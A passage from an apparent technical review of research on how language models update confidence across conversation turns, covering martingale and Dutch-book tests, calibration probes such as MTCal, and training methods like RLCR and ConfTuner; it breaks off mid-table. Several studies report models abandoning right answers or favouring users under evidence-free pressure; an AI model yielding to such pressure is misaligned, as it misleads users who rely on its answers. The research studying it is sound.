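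Akke and colleagues also used a test of how far beliefs move. It measures uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If updating is sound, the average squared movement of beliefs equals the average fall in uncertainty. In the example with the clue, uncertainty falls from 0.48 to an average of 0.36. The squared movement, added over A and not-A, is 0.08 if the clue appears and 0.18 if it doesn't. It averages 0.12, which equals the fall in uncertainty. More movement than that suggests overreaction, and less suggests entrenchment. Noise inflates the movement, so this test needs a correction too.

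With both corrections in place, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 all overreacted. The models proposed experiments over ten rounds to find the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions, and saw the results after each round. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to belong to the best combination. Their beliefs moved too much at every step and in every version of the prompt, including one that hid the chemistry entirely. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones.

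This result is compatible with the entrenchment that He and colleagues reported, because their experiments gave the model no new data while it reasoned, whereas these gave it a batch of results every round. A model could become more entrenched in a view when it reasons without new data and still give too much weight to whatever it reads next, much as Gemma 3 12B gave too much weight to criticism. A conversation contains both situations, so a tester should compute the slope separately for turns with and without new evidence.

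### Drift when a model reads its own answers

The clearest case of a turn without evidence is one where the model sees only its own earlier answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to list 100 answers to the same multiple-choice question, one letter per line, drawing each letter at random according to how likely the model thought each option was. Before each new letter, they measured the model's probabilities for all the options. Since the list contains no information about the question, these probabilities should not change systematically as it grows.

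In Llama 3.1 8B they did change, mostly over the first five answers or so, and then the average over many lists settled down. Kim and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period of a random simulation. They tentatively suggest that the growing list gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty, because the list repeats one letter when the model is sure and is mixed when it isn't. After two or three answers, the summary is still too short to be useful.

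They reduced the drift in two ways. The simpler was to ask the question the ordinary way up to five separate times and paste those "seed" answers into the prompt before the list. The other was fine-tuning, which penalised any gap between the model's average prediction for an early position in the list and its average prediction for a later one. The later prediction was the target, so that the model would start where it would otherwise have ended up. The training didn't use correct answers. It used questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and drift also fell on two other tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TinyMMLU (academic subjects). The results were similar for OLMo 3 7B, and the combination of training and seeds worked best.

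Whether the settled probabilities are any good is a separate question. The table shows accuracy and ECE for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once, the ordinary way | 78.0%, ECE 0.107 | 80.5%, ECE 0.125 | 61.2%, ECE 0.246 |
| List, no seeds | 50.0%, ECE 0.127 | 62.6%, ECE 0.162 | 46.0%, ECE 0.176 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0%, ECE 0.197 | 80.7%, ECE 0.126 | 61.2%, ECE 0.128 |
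| Trained, five seeds | 77.0%, ECE 0.067 | 80.5%, ECE 0.085 | 62.2%, ECE 0.157 |

Kim and colleagues write that the model has a coherent "true" belief which it fails to reach at the start. This is hard to accept given the second row, where the model was right on 50% of the CommonsenseQA questions when left to settle by itself, compared with 78% when simply asked. The seeds restored the accuracy, probably because they are ordinary answers. The long and unusual instruction to write 100 random letters may have made the answers less accurate before any drift began.

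Training improved Llama's calibration in most comparisons, but not reliably in OLMo 3 7B. With five seeds on TinyMMLU, OLMo's ECE rose from 0.15 to 0.30 after training. Kim and colleagues rightly conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound updating but doesn't guarantee calibration.

The evidence is also limited in scale. The drift measurements used 50 questions from the three tests, and the researchers left out any question on which more than half the lists broke the required format. They repeated the seeding experiment with OLMo 3.1 32B, but not the training. Five seeds raised that model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 56% to 75% and cut its ECE from 0.28 to 0.11. When the same model wrote a series of full solutions to mathematics and science problems instead of letters, the solutions also shifted at first and then became more alike.

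A stable average can hide a serious failure in single conversations. For example, a model might initially give answer B a probability of 60%, write B in 60% of conversations, and then become certain of whatever it wrote. Its probability for B becomes 100% in 60% of conversations and 0% in the rest. The average is still 60% and the martingale property holds, yet every conversation ends in certainty without any evidence. To catch this, a tester should run the same evidence-free conversation many times and report both the average and the spread of the final confidences.

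### A Dutch book spread over time

The two-ticket Dutch book exploits probabilities that a model holds at one moment. A similar set of bets exploits a model whose present probability differs from the one it should expect to give later. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such a model can lose.

Take the model that gives A 0.6 and expects the clue with probability 0.6, but suppose it would answer 0.45 after the clue and 0.20 without it. Its expected later probability is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.35, which is 0.25 below its present one. A bettor who knows this makes three trades, each at a price the model considers fair:

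1. Before the next message, sell the model a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true, for 60 cents.
2. At the same time, buy from the model a contract that will pay whatever price the model puts on that ticket after the message. Its fair price is 35 cents.
3. After the message, buy the ticket back at the model's new price, 45 or 20 cents.

The model pays 60 cents and receives 35, so it is down 25 cents. After the message, it pays out on the contract exactly what it receives for the ticket. It no longer holds any bet on A, so it has lost 25 cents regardless of the clue or whether A is true.

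To turn this into a share of the model's wealth, Reason and colleagues require that the model can always cover the most it might owe on what it has sold. Say it starts with one dollar and the bettor scales the trades by a factor s. After the first two trades the model has 1 − 0.25s dollars and may owe up to s dollars. The largest allowed s is therefore 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 cents, or 20% of its wealth. In general,

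largest sure loss = D / (1 + D)

where D is the distance between the two predictive distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a single yes/no claim, D is just the gap between the present probability and the expected later one. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of trades at the model's prices can guarantee more.

A person could object that nobody knows in advance how they will react to a message. For a language model the bettor can find out, because it is possible to try each message on a saved copy. That also gives a direct test for a conversation with a few possible next messages, such as a positive or a negative test result:

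1. In one copy, ask for the probability of the claim. In another, ask how likely each message is.
2. Add each message to its own copy and ask for the probability of the claim again.
3. Average the later probabilities, weighted by how likely the model said each message was, and compare the result with its present probability.

The test resembles the check on the law of total probability, except that the model receives each message instead of imagining it. Reason and colleagues take the weights from the model rather than from real data because, with real data, a poor forecast of the next message would look like an incoherent update.

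They also propose separating systematic drift from response to evidence by dividing the squared average shift by the variance of the later probabilities. In the example, this ratio is 0.0625 / 0.015, or about 4.2, so most of the movement would happen regardless of the message. A ratio of 1 would mean that drift and response contribute equally.

Their experiments used statistical models and models for tables of data, not chatbots, and in these experiments accuracy did not guarantee coherence. Some version of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets, but on every classification dataset its ratio was at least ten times that of a simpler and generally less accurate method. When a model used its predictions to choose which data to collect next, a larger ratio was associated with more distortion in how it scored the options. The harm from a changed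 choice depended on the model's accuracy, not on the ratio.

### What a passing score can hide

A model that never updates passes every one of these tests. If its stated confidence is 0.6 before and after each message, its average is 0.6, its Martingale Score is zero, its belief movement equals its uncertainty reduction because both are zero, and nobody can run the Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about coherence at one moment, noting that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

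Several other faults also leave the average at 0.6 when the clue has the probabilities given at the start.

| Model | After the clue | After no clue | Average | Slope of error on revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Never updates | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Undefined |
| Updates too little | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | +1.00 |
| Updates too much | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.33 |
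| Reads the clue backwards | 0.45 | 0.825 | 0.60 | −2.33 |

More turns would expose some of these models. The model that updates too much gives a probability of 0.90 after the clue, when it should give 0.80. If a second clue of the same kind may follow, its probability will fall to 0.84 on average, and the Martingale Score will turn negative. The score won't detect the model that never updates, however long the conversation runs.

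The last column shows a test that uses outcomes. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) regresses the forecast error (the outcome minus the new forecast) on the revision (the new forecast minus the old one). If the revisions are sound, the remaining error is unpredictable, so the slope is zero. A negative slope means the revisions were too large. When a language model forecast the next value of a random series, the slopes were significantly negative at all six levels of persistence in the series. If a model makes no revisions, the slope can't be computed, so the tester should also report the average size of the revisions.

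A comparison with known correct probabilities, as in the coin-flip test, would also expose a model that never updates. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) correlates a model's belief changes during a game with the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. In early rounds, beliefs read from inside the model followed the rule much more closely than its stated beliefs did. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still score 1. Filbry and colleagues detect updates of the wrong size by measuring the distance between the model's distribution and the one Bayes' rule gives. In their test, models identify an invented protein from experiments with known probabilities. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact answer and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could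 run code, they also came close to the correct answer on problems that have no exact formula.

Few users state the probabilities behind what they say. For real events, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) provides past human forecasts as a reference, showing how opinion moved when news arrived. A tester can also keep the facts fixed and change only how the model receives them. Samanta and colleagues did this with Reddit posts about personal conflicts, asking Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models whether the poster was in the wrong. Models favoured the poster more when they discussed the conflict with a simulated poster than when they only read the same evidence, and the bias persisted through the conversation.

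## Correcting confidence at each turn with a separate probe

If a model's confidence becomes inaccurate after a user objects, the operator can correct the confidence score without changing the model. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called MTCal. It uses a probe, a small network that estimates from the model's internal activations how likely the current answer is to be right.

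### Calibration error at turn T

ECE@T is the expected calibration error of the answers given at turn T alone, and ECE@D is the expected calibration error of the pooled answers from all turns.

Pooling lets errors at different turns cancel, and it also gives little weight to a turn with few answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the error of token-probability confidence was 6.4 points at the first turn and 26.4 at the second, but only 9.4 when pooled.

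The user's message made calibration worse at the second turn. After the model's first answer, the researchers sent one of eight messages at random, such as "Are you certain about that?", a claim that most people would disagree, an insult, or a suggestion of a different answer. None contained evidence. Between the first and second turns, the calibration error rose by 20.0 points on TriviaQA, 14.2 on SciQ (science exam questions) and 10.3 on NQ (questions people typed into Google). Of the conversations in which confidence rose, 23.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one.

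Some of the rise in error may not be due to persuasion. Tran found that a neutral request to answer again was enough to raise token-probability confidence in Qwen2.5-7B, and the eight messages don't include such a request.

### How MTCal works

1. Run a set of conversations and mark every answer right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge.
2. At each turn separately, sort the answers into groups by token-probability confidence and compute each group's accuracy. This accuracy is the target for every answer in the group.
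3. Take the model's last hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token in its final layer, and average them over the tokens. Call the average z̄.
4. Feed z̄ to a network with two layers, which returns the confidence c = W₂ φ(W₁ z̄ + b₁) + b₂. The W's and b's are the numbers the network learns, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function.
5. Adjust the W's and b's to bring c close to the target, leaving the language model unchanged.

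The quantity to minimise is

loss = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) × Σₜ (target accuracy − cᵢₜ)²

where N is the number of conversations and Tᵢ is the number of turns in conversation i. ECE@T itself can't serve as the loss, because sorting answers into groups makes it jump instead of changing smoothly as the network learns.

Suppose 200 first-turn answers have a token-probability confidence between 80% and 90%, and 160 of them are right. At the second turn, 200 answers fall in the same range, but only 90 are right. Computed separately for each turn, the targets are 80% for the first turn and 45% for the second. Pooling the turns would give all 400 answers a target of 62.5%, which is 17.5 points too low for the first turn and 17.5 points too high for the second.

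The targets depend only on the turn and the confidence group, so an operator could reproduce them with a lookup table that, for example, replaces any confidence between 80% and 90% at turn 2 with 45%. This needs log-probabilities but not hidden states or a network. Zhang and colleagues compare MTCal with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to correct token-probability confidence, but they apparently used one curve for all turns. A separate table for each turn would be a stronger baseline, and it is worth trying first for an operator who has marked conversations.

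### What the probe achieved

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. Errors are in percentage points, and the Brier score is multiplied by 100. DCal is the same probe trained to reduce the pooled error instead of the error at each turn.

| Method | ECE, turn 1 | ECE, turn 2 | ECE, pooled | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 41.7 | 25.9 | 27.8 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 25.5 |
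| Sampling agreement | 19.8 | 28.1 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| Token-probability confidence | 6.4 | 26.4 | 9.4 | 22.2 |
| Platt scaling | 12.9 | 26.4 | 11.5 | 23.2 |
| DCal | 6.6 | 21.3 | 8.4 | 22.6 |
| MTCal | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

The gap between 2.3 and 41.7 at the second turn overstates the probe's advantage, because MTCal was trained on 800 questions from the same dataset, with the same kinds of objection, while the stated confidences were not corrected. Comparing MTCal with DCal is fairer, and it still shows a large benefit from treating each turn separately.

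The result held when Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Across the nine combinations of three models and three datasets, MTCal's second-turn error ranged from 2.3 to 9.2 points, while the error of stated confidence ranged from 19.8 to 58.2. A probe trained on TriviaQA also worked nearly as well on SciQ and NQ. This tested the probe on new questions, but not on users who behave differently.

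Brier scores improved much less than calibration. For Gemma on SciQ, stated confidence had a better Brier score than MTCal (10.7 against 12.2), despite a larger pooled calibration error (16.4 points against 3.8). Stated confidence was therefore probably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Operators who use confidence to decide which answers to check should compare the two methods' AUROC before switching to the probe.

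Hiding the conversation worked surprisingly well for Llama. When the researchers computed token-probability confidence from only the original question and the current answer, Llama's second-turn error on TriviaQA fell from 26.4 points to 8.1. Qwen's fell only from 33.4 to 24.7, compared with about 3 for MTCal. This shortcut is safe only if the user's messages contain no evidence, because it would ignore, for example, a document the user supplied.

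In one published conversation, the model was asked for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. It answered "Henry IV" and repeated this through two objections, while MTCal's confidence rose from 65% to 69% and then 75%. When the model switched to "Henry of Grosmont", which is wrong, confidence dropped to 44%. The rise can be justified, since an answer the model keeps despite objections may well be right more often than one it abandons. But the probe seems to have learned to give lower confidence to any replacement answer. That is reasonable when none of the objections has substance, and it would be a mistake when the user has supplied a genuine correction.

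Zhang and colleagues ended each conversation when the model changed its answer, or after five turns. Their figures for the third turn and later therefore cover only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then, and they report none for turns after the answer changed. MTCal also doesn't make confidences coherent across answers. Unlike DINCO, it never compares an answer with the alternatives, so its confidences in two incompatible answers can add up to more than 100%.

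### Choosing words with the corrected confidence

ConfChat uses the probe while the model is writing. At each step, it takes the model's five most likely next tokens, tries each one, and gives it the score

s = 0.4 × the model's probability for the token + 0.6 × the probe's confidence after the token

At the first turn, ConfChat selects the token with the highest score. At later turns, it makes one list of candidate tokens from the first turn's input and another from the current conversation. If a token is on both lists, ConfChat adds its two scores.

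Suppose a model has said that a museum opened in 1962, and the user insists it was 1958. For simplicity, we treat each year as one token.

| Candidate | First-turn score | Current score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.62 | 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.44 | 1.06 |
| 1958 | 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.55 | 0.87 |

The current conversation alone would favour 1958, but the sum keeps 1962.

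ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3% on average, and accuracy then stayed fairly level as the objections continued. ConfChat did better than a system prompt telling the model to be wary of users' claims.

The rule favours the first answer regardless of the probe's output, because a token on both lists can score up to 2, while one that appears only after the user's message can score at most 1. This helps the model resist empty objections, but it would also make the model slower to accept a right answer it had not initially considered. Setting the weights to 1 and 0 would remove the probe but keep the merging, to test how much of the gain depends on calibrated confidence.

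ConfChat also takes a lot of compute, because it runs the model on up to ten candidates for every token it writes, whereas MTCal on its own uses activations that the model has already computed.

### Putting confidence into the conversation

*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG), that works through the text of the conversation. It writes a confidence score, calculated from the model's token probabilities, beside each of the model's answers in the history, so the score is available to the model when it responds to an objection. Testers normally try to avoid anchoring a model to its earlier confidence in this way, but CARG does so deliberately.

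Their benchmark has 700 multiple-choice questions. If a model's first answer is right, it then faces eight rounds of messages such as "Are you sure?" and "Most people disagree with this." To score stability, they use position-weighted consistency:

PWC = Σᵢ sᵢ × 0.45ⁱ

where i runs from 0 to 7 over the eight rounds, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer is right in that round and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1.82. GPT-4o scored 1.69 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 1.25.

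Because the factor is below one half, one early failure lowers the score more than all later failures combined. A model that is right only in the first of eight rounds scores 1.00, while one that is wrong only in the first scores 0.82. That ranking is backwards for a user who acts on the final answer, so a tester should also report accuracy in the last round.

With CARG, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 74.8% over the eight rounds, compared with 71.3% without it. The standard deviation of accuracy across rounds fell from 1.6 points to 0.6. GPT-4o had answered about 78% of the questions correctly at the start, so it kept about 91% of its right answers without CARG and about 96% with it. A method that stopped the model from ever changing its answers would score 100% on this test, because the test leaves out the questions the model first got wrong.

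The confidence values themselves probably don't explain CARG's effect. Without CARG, GPT-4o's average confidence was between 96.8% and 99.5% in seven of the eight rounds (the 79.9% published for the sixth looks like a misprint), so CARG would mostly have given the model values close to 100%.

These values are high partly because the formula takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of all five tokens in "The correct answer: X". The first four are nearly certain because the prompt specifies them. Even if the model gives its chosen letter a probability of only 25%, the mean is still 0.25^(1/5) = 76%.

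CARG did not help newer models. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, repeated the test with nine reasoning models. GPT-5.1 kept 98.5% of its right answers without CARG and 98.3% to 98.4% with it. It kept 98.9% when CARG used random numbers between 50% and 100% instead of real confidences.

They offer explanations for why random numbers did better, but the difference is probably noise. GPT-5.1 also scored 98.9% without CARG in their main test, so running the same set-up twice changed the result as much as changing the method did. There was also little room for improvement. Their finding that confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57, is more informative. They blame overconfidence caused by long reasoning. The five-token formula would produce about the same narrow range of confidence scores,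 75% to 100%, anyway, but it hardly changes their order, so it can't explain the low AUROC.

On the three small models, Zhang and colleagues found that CARG beat the warning prompt and ConfChat beat CARG.

### Whether a probe would work elsewhere

MTCal needs the model's hidden states, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it. The models in the experiments date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their answers had to be phrases of one to four words, so one confidence score per answer was enough, but a long reply would need a score for each claim.

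Probes can also work on newer models, at least for single prompts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of real events would be right. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's calibration error was 0.054, compared with 0.287 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.102, compared with 0.255. These probes were trained on right-or-wrong labels, so a probe can be well calibrated without using group accuracy as its training target.

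A further problem is that the meaning of a model's activations can change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*). They then replayed a conversation in which the model spoke of the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. On questions about chakras, the direction reversed, so false answers looked true. Basic science questions were mostly unaffected. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and slight in the 4-billion one, so success with small models may not carry over to large ones.

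MTCal is partly protected because its training conversations include objections. But an operator should train and test a probe on the kinds of conversation users have with the product, including ones where the model plays a character.

### What the user still reads

A probe corrects the confidence number that the operator sees but doesn't change what the model tells the user, so the operator's log may show 45% while the user reads "I'm 95% sure".

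Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent accuracy and stated confidence largely separately. One direction in the activations predicted accuracy, another predicted stated confidence, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

The researchers then used a probe's estimate of the model's accuracy on a question to correct its stated confidence. They pushed the activations along the confidence direction until the stated confidence roughly matched the estimate. On competition mathematics, this cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each confidence reading was an average of 50 ratings that the model gave in a separate run without answering the question, so the method would be slow in a live chat.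 The researchers did not test it over several turns.

An operator can act on the disagreement without changing the model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends flagging an answer with high stated confidence and weak internal confidence, withholding it, or sampling more answers. The operator can also display the probe's figure beside the reply and tell the model not to state a confidence. That figure should stay out of the conversation history, or the model will read it at the next turn, as it does with CARG.

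## Training models to give coherent confidence

A probe does not change the confidence a model states, so a developer who wants to improve the confidence users see has to train the model. Most training methods use the Brier score as a penalty. The model answers a question and states its confidence, the developer checks the answer, and training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between that confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

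Training with a Brier penalty can remove contradictions without checking for them. Lowering the confidences in the Baikal answers from 80% and 70% to 55% and 45%, so that they sum to 100%, reduces the summed squared error by 0.125 whichever answer is correct. Training that scores both answers therefore favours this change.

This protection disappears if the training set doesn't include the negation. Suppose the claim is true and the training set contains only the question about the claim. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and training lowers it by raising the 80% towards 100%. The score doesn't depend on the model's 70% confidence in the negation. If that figure stays the same, the complement sum grows from 1.5 to 1.7 while the Brier score on the training set becomes perfect. The 70% will probably move too, because the same network produces both answers, but the penalty doesn't control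 the direction. Ordinary question sets have this problem because the model states confidence only in the answer it chose.

### Rewarding calibrated answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident wrong answer costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty. Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

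reward = z − (q − z)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% scores −0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability of being right as its confidence. The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

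Some proper scores, such as the logarithmic score, cannot replace the Brier score here. With the logarithmic score, a calibrated answer at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty has to be bounded.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the examples had one or both of the needed paragraphs removed, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

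| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other data | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that judges confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

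With the correctness reward alone, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA and elsewhere, as it would for a model that always stated 100% confidence. RLCR avoided this with almost no loss of accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was again about the same.

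RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. The analysis accounts for a small part of the gain. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 without any analysis.

### Whether calibration training brings coherence

Damani and colleagues ran two consistency tests. In the first, they had the RLCR model write several separate analyses of the same answer and measured how much its stated confidence varied. For most answers, it varied little. But this test doesn't show that training made confidence steadier, because they plotted only the RLCR model, and a model that wrote 95% every time would show no variation.

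The second test is closer to the sums over rival answers. It takes several sampled responses to each question, averages the confidence for each distinct answer, and adds the averages, which should total at most 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, but by less than those of the model trained only for correctness.

That comparison makes RLCR look somewhat better than it is. If a model always states 100% confidence, its total is the number of different answers it gave, so any reduction in confidence would help. The test also covers only answers that the model produced. A model that gives the same answer every time with 100% confidence gets a total of 1, even if it would also give 70% confidence to a competing answer that someone else proposed.

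Other evidence suggests that better calibration doesn't reliably make confidence more coherent. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version trained further on human preferences, using 200 questions per test. The further training reduced the calibration error of sampling agreement from 0.365 to 0.325 but increased product-rule error by 15%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, step-by-step reasoning improved both measures, cutting product-rule error from 0.244 to 0.144, but it hardly changed how much confidence varied between paraphrases.

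### When training rarely tries a low number

RLCR can lower expected calibration error (ECE) while leaving confidence saturated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, the model stated confidence below 50% in under 5% of its responses. Training lowered ECE but didn't improve AUROC, because the model's stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

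The explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that the model writes. The push towards any one number is

probability of writing it × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, but states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 responses and 30% in the other two. The training push towards 30% is then about 0.008. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong.

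Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence by averaging the question's success rate with 100% for a right response or 0% for a wrong one. With a success rate of 60%, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all the responses is still 60%. The fine-tuning set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, so low targets appear as often as high ones. The model learns reasoning only from the right responses but learns confidence from all of them. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage improved calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy.

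Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling confidence numbers. Their loss uses the probability qᵢ that the model gives to writing each number i from 0 to 100:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (z − i/100)²

If a model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "50" after a wrong answer, its loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. The loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training on HotpotQA reduced average ECE over five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the loss covers every number, the model can learn to use a rare one without sampling it first. But the gradient towards each number is still proportional to its probability, so a heavily saturated model may learn slowly with this method too.

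### Distilling repeated answers into one number

A model can also be trained to state a confidence level that would normally take many samples to compute. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He then fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by that target.

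The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers, but it failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the share of answers with near-maximum confidence rose from 97.7% to 98.4%. The filter had removed nearly all the low confidence targets. The remaining 1,107 questions mostly had a target of 95%, so stating 95% every time was almost the best the model could do.

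In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli restored the other 893 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But accuracy was still only 49.7%, and the model almost always stated one of two confidence values: 95% for 498 of 1,000 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494, of which 22.3% were right. Both values were about 18 points too extreme. In a conversation, confidence stated this way would stay the same after moderately strong evidence, then jump by 90 points.

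The targets also differ slightly from sampling agreement, because Cacioli compared the model's answers with the answer key rather than with one another. His ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999, which he uses as the ceiling for distillation. The number of correct answers to a question nearly reveals whether the next one will be correct, so that ceiling is too high for any method that works without an answer key.

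### Penalizing incoherence itself

A developer can also penalize contradictions between answers directly, which needs no answer key.

In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou introduced Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which uses four templates for related questions and penalizes the model for the loss a Dutch book could force on it. They report that in tests of coherence it beat fine-tuning on the Brier score, both on the kinds of data used in training and on others. Their abstract gives no figures, doesn't identify the model or templates, and doesn't mention the effect on accuracy. The workshop paper they published under a changed title omits the method and calls fine-tuning against conjunction or entailment violations "unexplored". The reported win is therefore weak evidence. It is also a narrow result, because a method trained to reduce Dutch-book losses should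 do well on a test of coherence.

Dragonevskiy reports a similar method in enough detail to judge it. He limits the bettor to small sets of claims. The main experiments use pairs, for which the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked has a simple formula:

- **A claim and its negation:** |P(A) + P(not-A) − 1| / 2
- **One claim asked in two formats:** |P₁(A) − P₂(A)| / 2

The Baikal answers would have a loss of |0.8 + 0.7 − 1| / 2 = 0.25. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to an ordinary loss for answering factual questions correctly. The two formats were a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English.

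### Coherence without knowledge

A model can avoid this penalty, and pass the complement test, without knowing which claims are true, either by answering 50% every time or by choosing one side of each pair at random and stating certainty in it. The table compares some possible answers to a claim and its negation, assuming that 80% of claims of this kind are true.

| Confidence in claim / negation | Dutch-book loss | Expected Brier score, summed |
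|---|---|---|
| 80% / 70% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0% / 100% | 0 | 1.60 |
| 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.32 |

The Dutch-book loss is the same for the last three rows, but the Brier score differs. The training loss therefore has to include the Brier score, applied to the same claims as the penalty.

In his first experiment, which lacked this term, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with the Dutch-book penalty and the factual questions. The contradictions almost vanished, but two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on simple chains of inference fell to chance. Some of the collapsed answers were 50%, and others were extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the truth. The factual questions were evidently not enough to prevent the collapse.

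The second experiment added a Brier penalty on claims with known answers and on their negations. A later experiment tested the Brier penalty without the Dutch-book penalty. The table gives averages over the runs.

| Training | Runs | Loss, negation | Loss, two formats | Accuracy, facts | Accuracy, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
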